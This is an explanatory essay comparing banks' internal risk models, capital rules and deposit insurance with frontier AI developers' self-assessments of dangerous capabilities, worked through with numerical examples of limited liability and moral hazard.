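# Who bears the loss: bank risk models, AI developers' self-assessments and catastrophic harm

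## How bank capital, internal models and limited liability work

Large banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and regulators use those estimates to decide how much of the lending the banks' owners must fund with their own money. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also test their own products for danger, and they largely decide for themselves whether to release them. Both arrangements raise the question of what a firm loses if it understates its own risk.

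Much of the answer depends on who bears the loss when a self-assessment is wrong. Banks are easier to start with because a bank's accounts show the order in which people lose money.

### Who pays for a bank's losses

Suppose a bank has made £100 million of loans. It raised £92 million of that from depositors and lenders, whom it must repay. The other £8 million came from its shareholders, partly as money they paid for their shares and partly as past profits that the bank kept. That £8 million is the bank's capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and takes losses before any creditor does. Capital is a source of funds, and this bank has already lent it out along with the rest. People often speak of banks "holding" capital, which suggests money set aside, but Farag, Harland and Nixon warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a primer from the UK's central bank, that the phrase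 is misleading.

Suppose borrowers fail to repay 5. The loans are now worth 95 and the bank still owes 92, so the shareholders' stake falls from 8 to 3. Depositors and lenders lose nothing. A 5% loss on the loans has cost the shareholders more than 60% of their stake.

Suppose borrowers fail to repay 15. The loans are then worth 85 and the bank still owes 92, so it is insolvent. The shareholders lose their 8, but nobody can make them cover the remaining 7. The bank's depositors and lenders, or whoever has promised to compensate them, such as a deposit insurer, bear that loss.

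| | Before | Loss of 5 | Loss of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of loans | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Left for shareholders | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Shortfall for others to bear | 0 | 0 | 7 |

A bank covers the losses it expects through the interest it charges, and holds capital to absorb losses beyond that. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects 5% of them to pay nothing back. Ignoring its other costs, it breaks even by charging each borrower slightly more than 5% interest. Losses can exceed the expected amount in a deep recession, when many borrowers default at once and the collateral behind their loans loses value.

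### Risk weights and internal models

The capital a bank needs depends on what it has lent against. Regulators give each kind of loan a risk weight, a percentage by which they multiply the loan amount before applying the capital ratio, so riskier loans need more capital.

Suppose the bank has 40 in mortgages with a risk weight of 20% and 60 in business loans with a risk weight of 100% (all the figures for this bank are invented). Its risk-weighted assets are 8 plus 60, or 68, and its capital of 8 is 11.8% of that. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) puts the appropriate benchmark for the UK banking system at about 13% of risk-weighted assets. The benchmark counts only Tier 1 capital, the better-quality kind, which is mostly shareholders' equity. If it applied to this one bank, the bank would need 8.84 and would be about 0.8 short.

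Then the bank re-estimates the risk of its business loans, and their weight falls from 100% to 70%. Risk-weighted assets drop to 50, so the bank needs only 6.5 of capital and has 1.5 to spare. It can pay that out to its shareholders or use it to support roughly 16 of new business lending. The borrowers' chance of going bust has not changed. If the new estimate is right, the bank has stopped carrying capital it did not need. If the estimate is too low and the bank has paid out the 1.5, the shareholders have 6.5 to lose instead of 8, and a loss of 15 leaves more for others to bear.

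Under the standardised approach, regulators set the weights. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval may use its own estimates in the calculation. The statistical model that produces those estimates is the bank's internal model. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*, a chapter of the standards that national bank supervisors agree on together, sets out the rules for this approach.

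The main estimates are the probability of default (the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year), the share of the debt that the bank would then lose, and the amount the borrower would owe at that point. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. For example, a £1 million debt with a 1% probability of default and a 40% loss has an expected loss of £4,000 a year. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, distinguishes two versions of the approach in its *Overview of the revised credit risk framework*. Banks supply only the probability of default in the "foundation" version and all three estimates in the "advanced" version. In both, regulators set the formula that turns the estimates into a capital requirement.

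Supervisors let a bank supply the inputs mainly because it knows its borrowers better than they do. That also makes a generous estimate hard to spot. When a bank's risk weights fall, the change looks the same to an outsider whether its loans have become safer or its model's estimates have become more generous. The Bank of England has a similar problem interpreting the decline in average risk weights across the UK system. It finds some evidence that banks' exposures became less risky over the past decade, but it also sees growth in complex, opaque lending, where errors in measuring risk are more likely to matter. Partly for that reason, UK regulators also impose a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without using risk weights. For the bank in the example, a simple version of this ratio is 8% both before and after it re-estimates the risk of its business loans.

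### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

The shareholders in the example lost 8 rather than 15 because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. The rule covers companies generally, though in exceptional cases courts set it aside and make a shareholder, often a parent company, pay for harm the company did. Banks are unusual because they must have a certain amount of owners' money in the business to begin with. In the 1980s, the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell found that American states typically required no minimum capital to set up a company. Delaware had no minimum, and Kentucky had abolished its minimum of $1,000.

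*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the consequences for safety. Shavell calls a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm is judgment-proof for the remaining $70,000, and will treat the accident as if it had done only $30,000 of harm.

Let p be the probability of a disaster, H the harm it would do to outsiders, and W the firm's payable assets, meaning what it could actually hand over to victims afterwards. If the firm must pay for whatever harm it causes, the expected cost to society is p × H, while the firm behaves as if the expected cost were

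p × min(H, W),

that is, p times the smaller of the harm and its payable assets. (Shavell writes the case where assets fall short as p(x)·y, with y for assets and x for the level of care.) The bank's shareholders were in the same position. Their loss was the smaller of the bank's loss and 8.

Society does best if the firm keeps spending on safety until another dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. But the firm stops when another dollar saves it only one dollar of its own expected payments, which happens at a lower level of spending if W is smaller than H.

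A hypothetical chemical company shows the size of the gap. It has $50 million in assets that could be used to pay damages. Each year there is a 1% chance of an explosion at its plant that would do $1 billion of harm to the neighbours. For $2 million a year, the company could install and run a system that halves this chance to 0.5%. The system would be worth having, because it would cut expected harm from $10 million to $5 million a year. But it would cut the company's own expected payment only from $500,000 to $250,000 a year, so a company that cares only about money would not install it.

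The company would buy this system if it had more than $400 million in payable assets, even if that didn't cover all the harm. But once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, any further harm doesn't affect its decision. It would treat an explosion that did $100 billion of harm the same as one that did $1 billion.

The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm must pay for harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care pays nothing, and Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive to take care. If the chemical company has $300 million, the safety system saves it $1.5 million a year in expected payments under strict liability. That is less than the system costs, so the company does not install it. Under negligence, if a court would regard the system as proper care, installing it removes the company's whole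 expected liability of $3 million a year, so the company installs it. With only $50 million, it declines under either rule. Unlike strict liability, however, negligence may lead a careful firm to run a dangerous business that is not worth its risks, because the firm does not pay for the harm that remains.

That second distortion, doing too much of a dangerous activity, is separate from carelessness. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility might run the plant as carefully as it should and still have been wrong to build it.

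Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that for a firm with considerable assets, the problem arises only with large catastrophes, because the firm can pay for ordinary accidents. He also reviews an argument that limited assets can make care cheaper. If a company spends $2 million on safety and has a ruinous accident anyway, the spending costs its owners nothing extra, because the money would otherwise have gone to the victims. In principle, this could even lead a firm with few assets to take too much care. But the effect is smaller when disaster is less likely, and in the chemical example it reduces the real cost of the safety system only from $2 million to about $1.99 million. The formula also counts only money. Managers who could go to prison have a reason to be careful that does not depend on the company's assets. Shavell lists criminal liability among the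 possible remedies, but notes that it is costly to impose.

### What an AI developer's self-assessment consists of

An AI developer's self-assessment is its own judgment of how dangerous its model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. Most leading companies have written down how they make that judgment. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

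In the usual procedure, an AI developer first sets capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur produce a biological weapon or automating attacks on infrastructure. It tests the model, usually before release and often during training, and tries to draw out everything the model can do, so that a weak result reflects the model's limits rather than inadequate testing. It compares the results with the thresholds, decides what safeguards the model needs against misuse and theft, and then decides whether to release it. Developers commonly publish the test results and a description of the safeguards in a report known as a system card. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

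OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR examined, defines "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches High if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI requires itself to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release it.

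Deciding how much help counts as "meaningful" takes considerable judgment. OpenAI once described its deep research system, without safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which placed it just below a threshold that would have been burdensome to cross. That description may well have been accurate, but the company designed the test, ran it, interpreted the result and would have borne the consequences of a harsher one. Microsoft says openly that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave it flexibility.

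A bank with an internal model knows more about its own risks than any outsider. It uses that knowledge to grade itself, and a worse grade costs it money. The law has begun to require AI developers to grade themselves too, but it lets them choose much of the scale. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, including the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable.

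The resemblance is weaker in what the grade measures. A probability of default is a forecast that the bank and its supervisor can compare with the number of borrowers who defaulted. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI developers' published estimates mostly measure only what a model can do. In their account, a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, which would have to state how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Likelihood and severity depend on things a capability test often misses, such as who would want to misuse the model and what else would have to happen for them to succeed.

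When a bank's model rates its loans as riskier, the bank must hold more capital against them, so its shareholders have more to lose if the loans go bad. A developer that rates its model as more dangerous takes on more safeguards and perhaps a delay, but its owners could lose the same amount in a disaster whatever the rating. None of the nine common elements that METR identifies in the policies is money reserved for victims.

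## The case that shareholders' money keeps a bank's risk model honest

Bank shareholders have conflicting interests in how the bank estimates risk. They absorb losses first, so they need to know how risky its loans and trades are. But capital is their money and they would rather commit less of it, so they also gain when the bank reports a low estimate to its supervisor. Regulators who let banks use internal models rely on the first interest and write rules to limit the second.

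### Why regulators turned to banks' own estimates

The Basel Committee's original capital rules, agreed in 1988, used simple fixed risk weights. Chester Feldberg, an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told a conference that the rules had matched the best practice of large banks when they were agreed, but that banks' own methods had since moved well ahead of them (*Financial Services at the Crossroads*, New York Fed, 1998). In 1993 the committee also proposed fixed charges for market risk, the risk that a bank loses money on its trading when prices move. The banks asked to use their own models instead.

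A good argument against a fixed capital charge is that the supervisor who sets it knows less than the bank about the bank's portfolio and is less expert at measuring its risk, as a 1996 Chicago Fed article pointed out. The charge also depends on what the bank holds today, so it doesn't account for any plan to trade out of a position as prices change.

Fixed charges also encourage evasion. Parkinson (1998), in *Commentary*, describes regulatory arbitrage, in which a bank sells assets whose risk the rules overstate and buys assets whose risk they understate. Its required capital falls while its real risk may rise. Parkinson, then a senior official at the Federal Reserve Board, adds that raising the overall level of capital may not help much, because it makes arbitrage more rewarding without making it much harder.

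The argument from ownership is that banks would want good risk models even without a regulator. A bank that underestimates how many borrowers will default charges too little interest, and its shareholders bear the loss before anyone else does. William McDonough, president of the New York Fed, wrote in the conference volume that supervisors could build on the incentives banks already have to measure risk better.

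The regulators did not think this motive was enough by itself. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) acknowledges banks have an incentive to keep capital as low as possible, because that frees resources for profitable investments. So the rules that let banks use their own models also include ways to catch or offset low estimates.

### The 1996 market-risk rules

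Market risk was the first risk for which the Basel Committee let banks use their own models. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) requires a bank to calculate its value-at-risk every day. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period, which the committee set at 1% over ten trading days. A bank with a value-at-risk of £20 million expects to lose more than that in one ten-day period out of a hundred. The bank builds the model but must use at least a year of past prices.

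The bank's capital charge is the higher of yesterday's value-at-risk and three times its average over the previous sixty business days. If the average is £20 million and yesterday's figure was £25 million, the charge is £60 million.

Many banks objected to the multiplier of three, and some said their models were precise enough not to need one. The committee replied that large price moves happen more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that the past can be a poor guide, and that models don't capture exceptional events or trading within the day. Even a perfect model would need a multiplier. A year has about 25 ten-day trading periods, so the model's figure would be too low about once every four years, which is far too often for a bank to run out of capital.

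Parkinson calls three arbitrary. He thinks it is probably too high for most portfolios but may be too low for assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as emerging-market currencies. If so, a bank gains by moving its trading towards those assets, which brings back some of the evasion that internal models were supposed to end.

The regulators then check the model against what happened, a procedure called backtesting. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets the rules. Each day the bank compares its trading result with a one-day version of its value-at-risk (over ten days its positions would change too much for a fair comparison). A day when the loss exceeds the forecast counts as an exception. Every quarter the bank counts the exceptions in the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three. If there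 are more than four, the multiplier goes up.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many if the model covers 99% of days, as it should | Chance if it covers only 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | | |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
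| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 22.1% |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor can waive the increase only if the bank shows that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, except in rare cases of sudden market upheaval, and the bank must start improving its model at once. For the bank in the example, seven exceptions would raise the charge from £60 million to £73 million.

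The increases are large enough to remove most of the gain from a low estimate. Suppose a bank adjusts its model so that the forecast covers only 97% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, its value-at-risk and, at first, its capital charge fall by about 19%. But with the probabilities in the table, its multiplier would average about 3.63, against 3.05 for an honest bank. The bank would then save only about 4% of its capital charge and run a real chance of losing permission to use the model.

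Smaller errors are harder to catch. A model that covers 98% of days stays in the green zone 44% of the time, and the committee says that no cut-off would catch the bad models without also penalising many good ones. A backtest also cannot find trades that were never entered into the model. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader built up huge positions that he hid from senior management. Parkinson points out that a capital charge based on value-at-risk would not have saved it, because the hidden trades would not have entered the calculation. Even so, regulators kept backtesting, and the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* (2019) still includes a framework for it.

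### A proposal to let banks name their own limit

While the Basel Committee was settling these rules, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, proposed penalising the outcome instead of checking the model, an approach they called pre-commitment. The Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for public comment on the idea. The Board doubted that anyone could measure a one-in-a-hundred loss with much precision, and thought backtests had little power to expose a model that substantially understated losses.

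Under pre-commitment, a bank tells its regulator how much capital it will hold against trading losses over the next period, perhaps three or six months, and promises not to lose more than that. The regulator does not need to approve a model. If the bank's cumulative loss exceeds the amount, the regulator imposes a penalty that grows with the excess, such as a fine, a higher capital requirement or a restriction on trading. The Board also considered making the commitments public, so that a breach would damage the bank's reputation with investors. It wanted to keep the right to suspend penalties in a general market crisis.

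The attraction is that the bank uses everything it knows, including how quickly its traders can cut their losses. A small calculation shows how the penalty works. Let C be the capital the bank commits, L its loss, r the extra cost of funding itself with capital over the period, and f the fine for each pound of loss beyond C. The bank then chooses C to minimise

r × C + f × (the expected amount by which L exceeds C).

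Each extra pound the bank commits costs it r and saves it f in fines if the loss exceeds C. So the bank raises C until the probability of a breach equals r divided by f. If capital costs an extra 1% for the period and the fine equals the excess loss (f = 1), the bank commits enough capital to keep the chance of a breach at 1%. If the regulator wants a smaller chance, it raises the fine.

The same calculation shows the main weakness. A bank whose capital costs an extra 3% will accept a 3% chance of a breach under the same fine. To hold both banks to 1%, the regulator would have to set a different fine for each, which requires knowing what capital costs them. Parkinson says that regulators cannot learn this, or enough about each bank's investment opportunities, which also matter. Kupiec and O'Brien came to accept the point. In *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory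 Policy* (1998), they find that the best rule depends on such facts about individual banks and on the information needed to learn them.

A fine also has little effect on a bank that is close to failing, because the bank may never have to pay it. This is another case of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The Board raised the concern in its request for comment and asked whether limiting the scheme to adequately capitalised banks would solve it.

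Ten large banks, including Citicorp and J.P. Morgan, tried the scheme for four quarters from October 1996. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998) reports that none of them lost more than it had committed, and that their commitments were generally well below what the 1996 rules would have required. Jill Considine, who headed the association of banks that ran the trial, had earlier told American Banker that the banks were being conservative because they did not want their peers or their regulator to see a breach (*Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed*). The banks concluded that the scheme worked, and wanted public disclosure to be the only penalty for a breach.

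The trial gives little support for that conclusion. Parkinson observes that all ten banks made money on trading in every quarter, so they would have passed even if they had committed nothing. By 1998 the Basel Committee was not actively considering pre-commitment. According to Parkinson, most regulators expected the 1996 rules to work well. He suggested a compromise in which a bank could choose a charge below three times its value-at-risk, subject to a floor. If its losses exceeded the amount it chose, it would go back to a multiplier above three.

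### The internal ratings formula

Basel II, the committee's revised rules of 2004, let banks use their own estimates for credit risk too, the risk that borrowers do not repay. Banks have less freedom here than under the 1996 rules, because the regulators supply the model.

That model starts from a simple idea about default. A company defaults if the value of its assets falls below what it owes. Part of the change in a company's assets comes from its own fortunes, and part comes from the state of the economy, which affects all borrowers together. In a large portfolio the individual fortunes roughly cancel out, so a disastrous year for the bank is a disastrous year for the economy. The regulators take the economy's worst year in a thousand, work out how many borrowers would default in it, and require capital for the losses beyond those the bank expects in an average year. For a loan to a company,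 the capital requirement as a share of the loan is

K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | Capital required for each pound lent |
| PD | Probability of default, averaged over good and bad years |
| LGD | Loss given default: the share of the debt lost if the borrower defaults in a downturn |
| M | Maturity of the loan in years |
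| N | The standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability |
| G | The inverse of N, which turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations |
| 0.999 | The confidence level: losses should exceed capital only once in a thousand years |
| R | Correlation: how strongly the borrower's assets move with the economy |
| b | An adjustment for maturity, because a long loan has more time to deteriorate |

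The regulators set R and b by formula. For companies with annual sales of at least €50 million, R lies between 12% and 24%:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

Here e is the base of the natural logarithm, ln. Multiplying K by 12.5 (1 divided by the 8% minimum capital ratio) gives the risk weight.

For a loan of 100 with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the term (M − 2.5) × b is zero, but dividing by 1 − 1.5 × b still raises the capital requirement.

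| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the worst year in a thousand | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | 6.31 | 4.40 |
| Minus the expected loss (PD × LGD) | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Unexpected loss | 5.86 | 4.17 |
| Multiplied by the maturity factor | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Capital required | 7.39 | 5.57 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The results match the committee's table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which gives risk weights of 92.32% and 69.61%. Halving the probability of default cuts the capital by about a quarter, or 1.82 for each 100 lent. On £10 billion of such loans, that frees £182 million. The capital falls by less than half because the regulators assume that safer companies move more closely with the economy, and because a safe borrower has more room to deteriorate.

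The same table shows what the committee hoped to gain by dropping a flat charge. The capital for a company loan is 2.37 per 100 if the probability of default is 0.1%, and 11.99 if it is 5%. A flat charge of 8 would be more than three times the capital for the safe loan and a third less than the capital for the risky one, so a bank would have good reason to keep the risky loan and sell the safe one.

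The committee chose the high confidence level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates. Suppose the true probability of default is 1% and the bank uses 0.5%. Under the formula, leaving aside the maturity adjustment, the bank's capital and provisions would run out about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000. That risk is still small, but it is four times what the regulators meant to accept. The calculation assumes that the regulators' model is right and that the bank's estimate is off by no more than a factor of two.

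The committee has since limited what a bank can gain from low estimates. Under the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure produced by the regulators' standard method. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the limit has led large banks to consider giving up their own models.

### What has to be true for the case to hold

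The argument holds only if the owners bear the loss. In the earlier example, the shareholders bore only the first 8 of a loss of 15. Their stake therefore gives them a strong reason to estimate ordinary losses accurately but a much weaker reason to do the same for extreme losses, which are why capital requirements exist. Creditors could give the bank that missing reason by charging it more when it is risky, but, as Parkinson says, government guarantees weaken their reason to do so.

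Owners who bear all of a bank's losses have a reason to know its true risk, but not necessarily to report it. A bank could charge interest as if 1% of its borrowers will default and tell its supervisor 0.5%. Whether banks have done anything like this is an empirical question. In principle, only a penalty or the supervisor's scrutiny would make the two numbers match.

The loss must also arrive soon enough to matter to the people who choose the estimate. A trading desk learns its result every day, and under pre-commitment a bank would have faced the consequences of its estimate within months. A loan may last for years, and loan losses cluster in recessions. A low estimate reduces the bank's capital requirement as soon as the supervisor accepts it. By the time a recession comes, the managers who chose the estimate may have left, and some of the shareholders who received the dividends may have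 sold their shares.

Finally, errors must become visible. The 1996 test works because a bank produces about 250 trading results a year. The credit formula estimates losses in the worst year in a thousand, and a loan portfolio produces only one annual result a year, so nobody could run an equivalent test on it. Supervisors can still compare the probability of default with the number of borrowers who defaulted, but to catch an error they need records that run through a recession. Because a few terrible years pull up the average, the formula implies that a large group of borrowers with a true probability of default of 1% will have a default rate of only about 0.48% in a typical year. A bank that had put the figure at 0.5% would therefore look accurate or too cautious in about half of all years. McDonough listed the shortage of historical data on defaults among the problems that banks still had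 to solve.

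## The case that deposit insurance and bailouts had already shifted the losses

Critics of internal models accept that bank shareholders lose money first. But they object that the shareholders' stake is small, and that governments had weakened lenders' incentive to charge the bank more for taking risks. A lender who could lose money asks for more interest when the borrower takes more risk, but a depositor with a government guarantee has no reason to. The critics therefore expect moral hazard, meaning that the bank takes less care because someone else bears the loss.

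### A gamble that loses money and pays the owners

Take the bank from the earlier example, with £92 million from depositors and £8 million from shareholders. For simplicity, suppose that deposits earn no interest and that a public insurer guarantees them for free. The bank can buy safe assets, which will still be worth £100 million in a year, or make property loans that are equally likely to be worth £120 million or £76 million. The loans will be worth £98 million on average, a loss of £2 million.

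| | Safe assets | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of assets | 100 | 120 | 76 | 98 |
| Depositors receive | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Shareholders receive | 8 | 28 | 0 | 14 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The gamble raises the shareholders' average result from 8 to 14 and costs the insurer an average of 8. The insurer's cost exceeds the shareholders' gain of 6 by 2, which is the average loss on the loans.

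Without insurance, depositors who knew about the gamble would want a promise of 108 in return for their 92, because they would get only 76 if it failed. The shareholders would then receive 12 if the gamble succeeded and nothing if it failed, or 6 on average. That is 2 less than they get from the safe assets, so the shareholders would bear the whole cost of the gamble and have no reason to take it. This depends on the depositors knowing what the bank will do with their money before they set the rate.

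The numbers are invented, but the Minneapolis Fed's *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* describes the same mechanism. Insured depositors do not ask for extra interest, the bank's owners keep the higher return if a risky project succeeds, and the insurer bears most of the loss if it fails.

### Deposit insurance as an option

The economist Robert Merton priced this guarantee in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (1977) by treating it as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. The holder gains if the market price falls below the fixed price and can ignore the option otherwise. For a bank, the fixed price is what it owes its depositors. A bank whose assets fall below its deposits fails and "puts its assets to the FDIC", the US deposit insurer (Krainer, 1998, *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics*). In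 Krainer's example, the insurer takes assets worth 76 and pays out 92.

*Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries* (McCulloch, 1978) describes the option as belonging to depositors and shareholders together, since the depositors receive the money. But depositors who accept the safe interest rate give up any payment for risk, so the value of the guarantee goes to the shareholders unless the insurer charges for it.

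Economists can price an option without knowing how likely each outcome is. In Krainer's example, a share costs $20 today and will be worth either $25 or $15. An investor who buys three shares and ten options to sell at $18 ends up with $75 either way. That package carries no risk, so it must earn the risk-free interest rate. At a rate of 5%, each option must cost $1.14.

The same method works for a bank. Suppose its assets are worth 100 today, the interest rate is zero, and the assets will either rise or fall by the same amount. The insurance is then worth half of what the insurer would pay if the assets fell.

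| Assets in a year | Deposits | Capital paid in | Value of the insurance | Value of the shareholders' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 or 95 | 92 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 110 or 90 | 92 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 120 or 80 | 92 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 120 or 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In each row, the shareholders' stake is worth the capital they paid in plus the value of the insurance. These assets are fairly priced, unlike the property loans, so the shareholders' gain comes entirely from the insurer. The gain is larger when the assets are riskier and smaller when the bank has more capital.

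In *Deposit Insurance and Bank Regulation*, a 1977 staff report published as a journal article in 1978, Wallace and Kareken worked out how a bank with guaranteed deposits would behave. If the premium does not depend on risk, every increase in risk makes the guarantee more valuable, so a bank that serves its shareholders wants the riskiest assets regulators will let it hold.

One remedy is to charge riskier banks more. McCulloch notes that American banks at the time all paid a set premium and followed "more or less arbitrary" rules on capital and activities. He mentions a proposal to let banks choose their own risks within reason and pay what the insurance was worth. William Sharpe, a finance economist, proposed holding the premium fixed and calling a bank's capital adequate when the premium covered the fair value of the insurance. McCulloch treats these as versions of the same idea, because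 either way the shareholders pay for the risk. Both require someone to measure the risk correctly. McCulloch warned that the normal distribution would greatly understate the value of the insurance, because it makes sudden large losses look too rare.

American officials were still debating the price of deposit insurance a decade later. In January 1989 the US Treasury briefly proposed a 0.25% fee. According to Thomson and Todd, in *Rethinking and Living with the Limits of Bank Regulation*, the rationale was that depositors increasingly relied on the insurance instead of judging for themselves whether a bank might fail.

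### Lenders who expect a rescue

Deposit insurance usually has a limit, and it does not cover the bondholders and other firms that also lend to large banks. Those lenders have a reason to watch the bank unless they think the government would rescue it.

In the example, uninsured lenders who rule out a rescue ask for 108. If they see an even chance that the government would repay them in full after a failure, they ask for only 97.3, and the gamble gives the shareholders 11.3 on average. Shareholders gain more on average from the gamble than from the safe assets once lenders think the chance of a rescue is above one in seven. A government can therefore encourage the gamble without promising a rescue.

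The rescues of 2007–09 gave lenders good reason for that expectation. The American and British governments, among others, bought shares in large banks and guaranteed some of their borrowing. Switzerland used taxpayers' money to rescue UBS, according to the Swiss news agency AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026). Shareholders of the rescued banks often lost heavily, but most of their lenders got their money back. The main exception was Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008. The panic that followed made governments less willing to let another large bank fail.

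The measured public cost of such rescues depends heavily on the accounting method. A cash account subtracts what the government got back from what it paid out, so a rescue can look free, or even profitable, if the banks recover. A fair-value account estimates what a private investor would have charged for taking the same risk at the time. In the example, the insurer pays nothing half the time, but its guarantee is worth 8 from the start. McCulloch similarly argues that an insurer should keep the premiums it collects in quiet years, because some losses arrive only "once every 10 or 100 years" and then hit all the banks together. The fair-value method is better for judging incentives, since shareholders benefit from a guarantee whether or not the government ever pays. Neither method counts the income that people lost in the recession.

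Researchers have tried to measure the value of expected rescues, known as the too-big-to-fail subsidy. One approach compares what large and small banks pay to borrow, but large banks may borrow more cheaply for other reasons, such as having bonds that are easier to sell. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, instead used the prices of put options on American bank shares. An investor who fears a crash can buy a put on each bank separately, or one put on an index of the whole financial sector. The separate puts cost more because they pay out even when a single bank falls alone. Banks tend to fall together in a general crisis, so the gap between the two prices should shrink. During the 2007–09 crisis, it instead grew to four times its 2003–2007 level.

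Kelly and colleagues argue that insurance against a collapse of the whole sector was cheaper because investors expected the government to step in. This insurance took the form of options on shares, so the guarantee they detected had value for shareholders as well as lenders. The evidence is indirect, since other things can distort option prices in a panic, including a shortage of sellers.

### More equity, and the defenders' reply

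In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue that banks should fund themselves with far more equity, measured against total rather than risk-weighted assets. Bankers object that equity is expensive because shareholders want a higher return than lenders do, but the economists reply that this is partly because shareholders' stake is so small. A £5 loss takes 63% of an £8 stake but only 25% of a £20 stake, so shareholders in a bank with more equity risk less on each pound and should accept a lower return. Debt remains cheaper for banks mainly because of government guarantees and tax systems that favour interest payments. In Admati and Hellwig's view, taxpayers bear the cost of these advantages, so society is no poorer when a bank loses them.

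The option table also shows why shareholders would resist raising capital. Suppose the bank with the riskiest assets must raise its capital from 8 to 20 and use the new money to repay depositors. Its shareholders own a stake worth 14, pay in another 12 and end up with a stake worth 20. They lose 6, and the insurer gains the same amount.

Opponents of much higher equity say that deposits are useful because people use them as money, and that strict rules push lending to firms outside bank regulation. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz raise a different problem in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. A bank's franchise value is the future profit it can expect if it stays open, which its owners lose if it fails. In the example, a franchise value above 12 would deter the shareholders from taking the gamble. Capital requirements discourage gambling by putting more of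 the owners' money at risk, but in their model these requirements also encourage it by reducing franchise value. They recommend adding limits on the interest that banks may pay depositors, so that banks stay profitable enough for their owners to want to protect them.

Defenders of the regulatory system can accept almost all of the critics' theory. Guarantees stop depositors from running on sound banks, but they also weaken the discipline lenders would otherwise impose, and capital rules are meant to make up for this by restoring the owners' stake. If the bank in the example had to fund more than 20 of its 100 in assets with capital, the gamble would cost its shareholders more than it gave them, even with free insurance. Some earlier banking systems restored the stake instead by making shareholders pay in more money after a failure.

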